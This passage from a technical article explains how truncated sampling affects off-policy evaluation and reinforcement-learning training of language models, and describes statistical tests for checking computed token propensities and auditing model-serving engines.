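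Loosening the truncation is a milder option, but it requires a very high threshold. For the same model, top-p at 0.99 guarantees only that F is at least 0.7% over 500 tokens. Guaranteeing at least 95% requires a threshold of about 0.9999.

In training, no user reads the output, so sampling without truncation does less harm. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on responses that were up to several updates old. They set top-p to 1 and turned top-k off because their analysis needs the sampler to cover the whole vocabulary. Their paper gives the temperature as 0.95 in one place and 1.0 in another, but either value leaves every token possible. They did not compare these settings with truncated sampling, so their results don't show how much they helped.

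### Changing the question, or bounding the answer

A developer with only truncated logs can ask how the target would do if it were confined to reachable responses. The normalized estimator already answers this question. It evaluates a policy that draws from the target again and again until a response is reachable:

π(y | x) / F for reachable responses, and 0 for all others

(With several prompts, dividing by one overall average weight also gives more influence to prompts with a large F. Dividing by each prompt's own F avoids this.)

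This policy is well defined, but nobody is likely to deploy it. With F at 0.7%, it would need about 150 drafts per answer. Sachdeva and colleagues note that restricting a policy in this way also requires running the old policy on every new request and, after several rounds of updates, the whole sequence of old policies. Policies learned under the restriction did poorly in their experiments, and they suspect this is because the restriction often removed the best choices. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluation from logs, makes the general point that changing the target to fit the data can be useful but doesn't evaluate the original target.

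Bounds keep the original question and accept a less precise answer. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target's value into the part that the logs identify and the part that they don't. If feedback always lies between ℓ and u, then

E[w r] + ℓ × (1 − F) ≤ V ≤ E[w r] + u × (1 − F)

In the example, the value lies between 0.45 and 0.85, the two estimates from recoding the feedback. These are the bounds because one coding assigns the missing responses the lowest possible value and the other assigns them the highest.

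Before sampling error, the width of the interval is (u − ℓ) × (1 − F). For feedback between 0 and 1, a width of 0.02 requires F to be at least 98%. Over 500 tokens, this means the target can put only about 0.00004 of its probability outside the kept set at each step. With F at 0.7%, the interval covers 99.3% of the possible range, which is too wide to be useful.

Khan and colleagues narrow the interval by assuming that average feedback changes smoothly. If two cases are a distance D apart, their average feedback can differ by at most λD, where the analyst chooses the constant λ. For example, if λ is 2 and an observed case has average feedback of 0.7, a missing case 0.1 away must have average feedback between 0.5 and 0.9. On two partly simulated datasets, this assumption gave valid bounds that were tighter than those without it.

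They measure distance between contexts, such as users or prompts, for a fixed action. With a language model, the developer would need to measure distance between responses. The assumption is much harder to defend for responses, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes it by most measures but can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Predicted rewards can also fill in for the missing feedback. Sachdeva and colleagues add a predicted reward for every unsupported action, weighted by the target's probability of taking it. The remaining bias is the average prediction error over those actions, weighted by the same probabilities. For a language model, we could sample new responses from the target and have an AI judge grade the ones that truncated sampling could not have produced. But with F at 0.7%, the judge would supply the feedback for 99.3% of the target's responses, and the old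 logs would add almost nothing.

### Applying the saved kept set to the target

Training systems have a different fix, which is to reuse the kept sets that the engine saved, as described in the previous section. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls it "Keep Sampling Mask". An old version of the model generates the responses, and the trainer sets the logits of all tokens outside the saved set to minus infinity in the new version too, which gives

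π_S(v) = π(v) / π(S) for tokens in S, and 0 for all others

where π(S) is the new version's total probability for the saved set. Both versions now choose from the same tokens, so every response that the masked version can write is reachable. The average weight is 1.

DeepSeek truncates sampling during training to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming the targets of updates. The mask removes the mismatch that truncation would otherwise cause between the old and new versions of the model. DeepSeek also reports that combining top-p sampling with the mask keeps the model's language consistent, but gives no measurements of that effect.

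Microsoft AI (2026) used the same method for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, with top-p set to 0.97. Without the mask, training diverged within a few steps. A higher threshold improved exploration but also made the masks larger and slower to transfer.

The method suits training for two reasons. First, the new version of the model is usually only a few updates away from the version that generated the data, so the two have nearly the same kept sets. Microsoft AI, for example, discards responses from a model more than 40 gradient steps old. Second, training requires a useful direction for the next update to a model that will again be sampled with truncation, not the value of the untruncated model.

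In an evaluation, applying the mask changes the target policy. At each step, the masked policy can choose only tokens to which the old model gave enough probability. In the five-token example, the saved set is the first four tokens. The new model gives these a total probability of 0.80, so the mask rescales their probabilities from 0.40, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.04 to 0.50, 0.075, 0.375 and 0.05. It removes the fifth token, which the new model could sample under its own top-k setting, and restores the second and fourth, which that setting would exclude.

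The altered target also differs from the target redrawn until its response is reachable, for the same reason that masking and conditioning differed for grammars. In the example with openings A and B, the mask leaves both openings at 0.5. Redrawing gives A a probability of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, because responses that open with A are more often reachable. The methods therefore give different results from the same logs:

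| Method | Result | Policy it evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimator | 0.45 | the target, with feedback of 0 for unreachable responses |
| Dividing by the average weight | 0.75 | the target, redrawn until reachable |
| Saved kept set | 0.50 | the target, confined to the old kept set at every step |
| Bounds | 0.45 to 0.85 | the original target |
| Untruncated share of traffic | 0.61 | the original target |

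The saved set is a reasonable approximation if the target almost never produces anything outside it. The developer can check this on fresh responses from the target, as for F. The average weight can't be used for this check because it is 1 by construction.

### The effect of missing support on training

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) explain why an uncorrected mismatch can damage a model in training even if the kept mass is close to 1. In the method they study, the model writes a group of responses to each problem. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, and the update raises the probability of the response's tokens in proportion to that advantage.

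Without truncation, adding the same constant to every advantage has no average effect, because the changes cancel over the vocabulary. Write ∇ for the change with respect to the model's weights, and p for the distribution of the model in training:

Σ p(v) × ∇ ln p(v) = ∇ Σ p(v) = ∇ 1 = 0, summing over the whole vocabulary

With truncation at a temperature of 1, the engine draws from μ(v) = p(v) / K, and the sum covers only the kept set:

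Σ μ(v) × ∇ ln p(v) = ∇K / K, summing over S

This is not zero. A positive constant moves probability into the kept set, and a negative one moves it out. Wang and colleagues prove that a positive constant lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and that a negative one raises it. This "sign law" holds for top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1. Temperatures above 1 without truncation reverse both effects.

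The advantages in a group add up to zero, but a constant can remain when trainers give every token equal weight, as many do, because long responses then count for more. Long responses also fail more often, which makes the average advantage per token negative. In these experiments, excluding responses that reached the length limit, as some trainers do, made this average positive.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems, with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95. Entropy rose by 0.0119 nats per training step when over-length responses counted as failures, and fell by 0.0094 when the trainer excluded them. With untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1, entropy changed by about 0.001 or less under either rule. At a temperature of 1.2, entropy fell when over-length responses counted as failures and rose when they were excluded, as the law predicts. Even with top-p at 0.99,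 28% of the difference between the two rules remained.

The formula for truncated sampling also explains why token-level importance ratios left 98% of the drift, as noted earlier. The exact ratio is K for every kept token, so multiplying by it only turns ∇K / K into ∇K. This restores the right probabilities within the kept set, but drift remains because the engine never draws the discarded tokens, whose contribution would have cancelled it. When the mismatch is in temperature alone, without truncation, the engine can draw every token and exact ratios remove the drift.

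Renormalizing the trained model over the kept set removes the bias that truncated sampling adds to training updates, because the kept tokens' probabilities then sum to 1. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same correction by subtracting the average of ∇ ln p(v) under the sampler from each token's update. Its motivating example is a task in which every response gets a reward of 1, so the model has nothing to learn, but training with a mismatched sampler still changes it.

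Renormalizing raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy, as reported earlier, by an average of 8.8 points over four runs (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1). Untruncated sampling did about as well without a correction. In longer runs of the 2B model that counted over-length responses as failures, accuracy fell from 45.8% to zero by step 50 without a correction, but reached 69.2% by step 100 with renormalization. A third model, OLMo-3-7B, showed effects in the same directions, but the effect on entropy was only about an eighth as large, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

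These figures don't measure the bias of an evaluation. In training, a small bias in each update can compound because the updated model generates the next batch. An evaluation has no updates, and its bias is −(1 − F) × V_out, which can be large in a single pass over the logs, or zero if the missing responses would have received no reward. The remedies also differ. Renormalizing over the old kept set fixes the training problem, but in an evaluation it changes the policy being evaluated. The full product of exact ratios does little to prevent drift in training, but it is the correct evaluation weight for every reachable response.

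This matters to developers who borrow a trainer's code to compute the target's probabilities. Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers from 18 frameworks and recorded how each handles truncation:

| Correction for truncation | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Automatic | TRL's asynchronous trainer, prime-rl, NeMo-RL, slime (top-p only) |
| Optional, off by default | verl, SkyRL, Unsloth |
| Not needed, as the trainer rejects truncation | torchtitan |
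| None | TRL's standard trainer, OpenRLHF, open-instruct, Megatron-LM, ROLL, AReaL, torchforge, tinker-cookbook, ART, Atropos, rLLM |

Most of the trainers without a correction also sample without truncation by default, so they need no correction unless a user changes the settings. ROLL is an exception and defaults to a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50. Of the 55 training recipes with a disclosed sampler, 46 used no truncation and a matching temperature.

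The automatic corrections don't all compute the same probability. All but NeMo-RL reuse the engine's saved set, which gives the probability of a response under the altered target. NeMo-RL recomputes the set from the logits of the model in training, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils*. In an evaluation, this gives the response's probability under the target's own kept set, which is the right numerator if the target will run with those settings. The logs still lack the responses that only the target can produce.

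## Testing computed propensities before using them

A developer can check a computed propensity against the tokens that the engine actually drew. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, call this check one of the most critical steps in offline evaluation, although their system chose among only a few spelling corrections. The tests below start with the one that takes the least computation, which needs only some very short answers. The one that takes the most requires running the serving model over the log again.

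### Counting short answers

If a prompt has very short answers, the developer can draw many responses and count them. An answer with propensity μ should make up a share f of n independent draws that is close to μ:

z = (f − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ) / n)

In the five-token example, the first token has a probability of 0.645 if the engine applies temperature before top-p, and 0.621 if it truncates first. With 10,000 draws the standard error is 0.0048, so the two values are five standard errors apart. Each answer is one token plus an end token, so the test generates only 20,000 tokens, as many as 40 ordinary responses of 500 tokens.

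The fourth token distinguishes the two orders in far fewer draws. Its probability is 0.037 if the engine truncates first and zero in the other order, so 100 draws from an engine that truncates first have a 98% chance of including it. A useful first check is therefore whether any sampled answer has a computed propensity of zero.

Pearson's chi-squared statistic tests all the answers together:

X² = Σ (Nₐ − nμₐ)² / (nμₐ), summing over answers

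Nₐ is the number of times answer a appeared. The approximation behind this test is poor for rare answers, so the developer has to merge them. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use similar counts to audit companies that host open-weight models. Before sampling, they merge any category with an expected count below one, so that the results can't influence the grouping.

Counting sampled responses tests the whole system, including the chat template, inherited defaults and the code that draws the token. The draws must be independent, but a fixed seed or a cache may return the same answer 10,000 times. The test is weak evidence about long responses, because repetition penalties have hardly begun to act after one word and small errors go undetected. An error of 0.001 nats per token changes the propensity of a 500-token response by a factor of 1.6, but detecting that error on this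 prompt at two standard errors would take about 2.2 million draws.

### Counting the most likely tokens in a log

Ordinary logs already contain millions of draws. Let mₜ be the processed probability of the most likely token at step t, and let Xₜ be 1 if the engine drew that token and 0 otherwise. Then

z = Σ (Xₜ − mₜ) / √(Σ mₜ(1 − mₜ))

should behave like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Li and colleagues call a comparison of this kind an *arithmetic mean test*. In their version, the count is for one particular action and the sum is over its logged propensities.

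Suppose that in a log of 100,000 tokens, the computed probabilities of the most likely token, mₜ, add up to 80,000, but the engine drew that token 80,800 times. If mₜ(1 − mₜ) averages 0.1, the standard error is 100 and z is 8. The computed probabilities are about 1% too low for these tokens, an error of 4 nats over a 500-token response that contains 400 of them. Leaving out the kept-mass correction makes the probabilities too low in this way. With 2.5 million tokens, or 5,000 responses, even an error of 0.001 nats per most likely token gives a z of about 4.

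Tokens in a response depend on one another, which would normally make such a standard error wrong. But mₜ is already conditional on the earlier tokens, so Xₜ − mₜ averages zero whatever those tokens were. For any earlier step s,

E[(Xₛ − mₛ)(Xₜ − mₜ)] = E[(Xₛ − mₛ) × E(Xₜ − mₜ | tokens before t)] = 0

The covariances are zero, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the individual variances. Statisticians call such terms a martingale difference sequence, and a version of the central limit theorem applies to them.

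This holds only if the probabilities are right. If they are wrong, the errors within a response tend to be correlated, so a confidence interval for the size of the error should come from resampling whole responses. Wu and colleagues do this in their test on long outputs.

Splitting the count by date, server, position or the value of mₜ helps to locate an error, and can expose errors that cancel in the total. Splitting by the probability of the drawn token is invalid, because that probability depends on the outcome. For example, a drawn token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely token.

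*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real fault that this count is well suited to finding. For weeks, a bug in Anthropic's service systematically kept it from drawing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The count ignores how probability is spread among the other tokens. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, instead uses each token's *surprisal*, sₜ = −ln μ(yₜ). It compares surprisal with its expected value, the entropy Hₜ:

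z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal under the computed distribution, and the same martingale argument applies. If a developer used raw values in the five-token example, the average surprisal would be 0.27 nats below the entropy, and z would reach about −3.8 after 100 such tokens.

Surprisal has a blind spot of its own. If the engine really draws from Q and the developer has computed P, the average of s − H is

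D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wu and colleagues point out that the difference in entropy can offset the divergence. Suppose P gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the engine never draws the third and gives the other two 0.50 each. The average surprisal is 1.04 nats, exactly the entropy of P, and the first token appears as often as expected. Only a separate count of the second or third token reveals the fault.

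### The average importance weight

If the propensities are correct, the average weight should be 1 for any target policy that the serving policy covers completely, such as the same model with a smaller k. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) developed this test for recommendation systems. The test requires the serving policy's probabilities only for logged actions.

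Whether the test detects an error depends on the target policy. If the target is a copy of the serving policy and the same code computes both sets of propensities, every weight is 1 even when the propensities are wrong. London and Joachims give an example with three actions, where the logged propensities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 but the true ones are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. For a target that picks uniformly, the average weight is (0.5 + 1.5 + 1) / 3 = 1, so the test passes. For targets that always pick the first, second or third action, the averages are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the test fails for the first two.

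In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, London and Joachims' tests almost always detected when the least likely action was unavailable in 10% of the records. Testing every action separately was more sensitive but raised more false alarms.

The *harmonic mean test* of Li and colleagues is closely related to the arithmetic test. For an action with logged propensity p, each record contributes 1/p if the system chose the action and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, and the average should be 2. If the true probability is 0.8 but the logged value is 0.7, the average is 0.8/0.7 + 0.2/0.3 = 1.81. A record with p = 0.5 contributes exactly 2 either way, so the test can't detect an error there. Errors in the same direction on either side of 0.5 can also cancel, so this test should only supplement the arithmetic one. Li and colleagues ran both on about 15 million search impressions and found no major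 problems, though the tests had exposed faults in earlier versions of their data collection.

Neither kind of test can validate propensities estimated from the same log. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that setting each propensity to the action's overall frequency makes the average weight 1 for any target, even though the estimate can be badly wrong. In one version of their example, action A always satisfies 40% of users and never satisfies the rest, while B earns 0.7 from everyone. The old system recognised the first group and gave them A 90% of the time, but gave it to the others only 10% of the time. A's overall frequency is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, so its estimated value is 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86. Its true value is 0.40, so B is the better choice. A chatbot's operator could make the same mistake by routing users to different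 models and pooling the logs.

The average weight over long responses can be well below 1 even when every propensity is correct. Suppose the log-weight averages −0.025 nats per token and its total over 500 tokens is normally distributed. The total then has a mean of −12.5, and its standard deviation must be 5 for the expected weight to be 1. Half of that expected weight comes from weights above exp(12.5), about 270,000, which occur once in 3.5 million responses. A log of 100,000 responses will probably contain none of them, so its average weight will usually be far below 1. The standard error computed from the same weights will also be too small, because the missing weights account for most of the variance. London and Joachims' error bounds don't help, since they depend on the smallest propensity.

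A better method is to compute the weight after the first 1, 5, 10 and 20 tokens, keeping the final weight of any response that has already ended. These partial weights should also average 1. In the example, the average after 20 tokens has a standard error of only 0.004 across 100,000 records. If the average departs from 1, the length at which it does so helps to locate the error.

### Comparing logged and re-scored values

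If the log holds the engine's log-probabilities, the developer can re-score some of the responses and compute the gap at each token:

δₜ = ln μ̂ₜ − ln μₜ

The mean gap shows whether the bias is steady, and the largest gap shows whether a few tokens could dominate the result. Plotting the gap against token position helps identify the cause. For example, an incorrect sampling temperature affects the response from the first token, while re-tokenized text causes a sudden jump in the gap.

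A token with a re-scored probability of zero needs separate treatment, because it would make the mean infinite. The engine drew that token, so the zero is an error. Rounding may be the cause if the token ranks just outside the recomputed kept set, but if it ranks far outside, the truncation settings are probably wrong.

Training frameworks already report such gaps. The `log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics` setting in swift can record them without changing the training. Li's sample script for verl warns the user when the mean gap exceeds 0.1 nats per token, the effective sample size falls below 30%, or the average weight leaves the range from 0.5 to 2. These limits are far too loose for propensities. A gap of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 500 tokens, and is 125 times the average measured for an ordinary 16-bit vLLM engine. The developer should instead set a limit on the total gap over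 a response.

Both frameworks estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence in two ways. One is the average of −δₜ. The other, called k3, is the average of r − ln r − 1, where r = μ̂/μ. Subtracting one from the other gives

k3 − average of (−δ) = average of r − 1

This is the average-weight test for single tokens. If the logged values are the true sampling probabilities and re-scoring uses the same kept sets, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

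The sign of the mean gap can also reveal a mistake. Li notes that the first estimate can be negative, which happens by chance in small samples. A true divergence can't be negative, so if the estimate stays negative over a large log, there is a mistake. Most likely, the logged values are raw and the re-scored ones are processed. In the five-token example, this mismatch would make the re-scored values 0.12 nats higher on average. Forcing sampled tokens into the kept set can have a similar effect, because the re-scored probabilities then add up to more than 1.

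Agreement between the two sets of values doesn't prove that either is right. If both are raw, they match perfectly but are both wrong. The comparison also doesn't test the draw itself, so an engine could report correct probabilities and still fail to sample from them. Karvonen and colleagues make the same objection to methods that verify a model's internal activations, because a provider could write any text and compute matching activations afterwards.

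### Inferring settings that nobody recorded

Some logs omit the sampling settings. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how to infer top-k and top-p from outputs alone. The method counts the distinct first words generated in response to prompts with many almost equally likely answers, such as a request for random adverbs. Under top-k, the count approaches k on every suitable prompt, but under top-p it depends on the prompt, so a request for adverbs produces many more distinct words than a sentence that stops just before the name of a month.

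Ippolito and colleagues tested their estimates of k on 100 simulated systems for each of four models, with k between 1 and 500. The average error was between 0.9 and 2.3. They estimate the top-p threshold by counting the distinct answers to a prompt and adding up the known probabilities of that many top answers. When asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Four prompts gave thresholds between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but the researchers had no way to check these estimates.

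The top-p method requires a good guess at the distribution before truncation, which is hard to make when the temperature is unknown. Caching and routing between models can also look like truncation. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), written at about the same time, gives more attention to combined decoding strategies.

A developer who has the model's weights and the logged tokens can estimate the truncation setting more accurately than an outsider can. Under top-k, k must be at least the largest rank of any drawn token. Under top-p, the threshold must exceed the total probability of the tokens ranked above any drawn token. In the five-token example at a temperature of 0.7, this total is 0.842 for the third token and 0.952 for the fourth. If the third appears often and the fourth never does, the threshold is probably between those totals. Other steps have different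 totals, so a long log narrows the range quickly. But one misranked token can make the estimate wrong, so the estimate should be based on more than one token.

For temperature, the developer can choose the value that makes the logged tokens most likely. Without truncation, *API-TAIL* gives the slope of a token's log-probability as

d ln μ(yₜ) / dT = (sₜ − Hₜ) / T

The best-fitting temperature is therefore the one at which total surprisal equals total entropy. A developer who fits the temperature this way has to test it on other conversations, because the conversations used for fitting will pass the surprisal test automatically.

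### Checking an engine from outside

Customers and auditors usually see only text, so they compare it with the output of a trusted copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares how the service and the trusted copy answer simple requests, such as picking a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. The *rank-based uniformity test* uses scores from the trusted copy to rank one response from the service among many from the trusted copy. If the service samples from the same distribution, its response is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a typical set-up with 100 prompts and 100 trusted responses to each.

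Honest providers use different temperatures, penalties and system prompts, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* allows for this by fitting one temperature to the whole batch, then counting the responses whose surprisal score still exceeds 3. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the responses, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

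A pass is weak evidence for a propensity, however, because by design the method does not detect an incorrect temperature. A developer checking propensities should instead fix the temperature at its claimed value. Wu and colleagues add that a provider may recognise test prompts and treat them differently, or alter the configuration only some of the time. Intermittent changes in configuration can also affect an operator's own servers, which is a good reason to test each server and time period separately.

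*DiFR* offers a much stricter check if the provider and the verifier share a random seed. Many engines draw a token by adding random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit ℓᵢ and taking the largest result. The verifier can regenerate the noise and compute how far the returned token y fell short:

margin = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓ_y + T g_y)

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, and their noise values are −0.5 and 0.8. At the claimed temperature of 1, the scores are 1.5 and 1.8, so the engine should return the second token. If it actually uses 0.7, the scores are 1.65 and 1.56, and it returns the first. The verifier then finds a margin of 0.3 between the two scores at the claimed temperature.

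In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly despite rounding. A few thousand tokens from Llama 3.1 8B were enough to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The same change was harder to detect in a mixture-of-experts model when the honest baseline included two types of GPU. If truncation in the verifier's calculation excludes the returned token, the margin is infinite. The method caps the margin so that a rare rounding miss doesn't dominate the average.

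In 2014, Li and colleagues described a similar check for search engines, in which the system logs a seed with every random choice. A chatbot operator who logs seeds can replay the chatbot's draws in the same way.

### Matching symptoms to causes

Several errors can produce the same symptom, so the table lists the causes to check first.

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Short answers appear at the wrong frequencies | Wrong temperature, wrong order of operations, or a default missing from the log |
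| The engine drew tokens far outside the computed kept set | Wrong truncation settings, or an unrecorded change to the logits |
| The engine drew a few tokens just outside the kept set | Rounding during re-scoring |
| The most likely token appears more often than computed | Raw values in place of processed ones, a missing kept-mass correction, or too high a temperature in the calculation |
| The most likely token appears less often than computed | Missing penalties, too low a temperature in the calculation, or a fault in the sampler |
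| Every weight is 1, although the two policies have different settings | Raw values for both policies |
| The average weight is wrong after only a few tokens | Wrong propensities, or a target that the serving policy can't fully cover |
| The average weight falls below 1 only in long responses | Too few records to include the rare large weights, or a small loss of coverage at each token |
| Re-scored values are higher than logged ones on average | Raw values in the log, or sampled tokens forced into the kept set |
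| The gap is largest in the first few tokens | Wrong system prompt, date or chat template |
| The gap jumps at one token | Re-tokenized or altered text |
| The gap grows along the response | Penalties that count repeated tokens differently, or accumulated numerical differences |
| The gap begins on one date or on one server | A new engine version, checkpoint or configuration |
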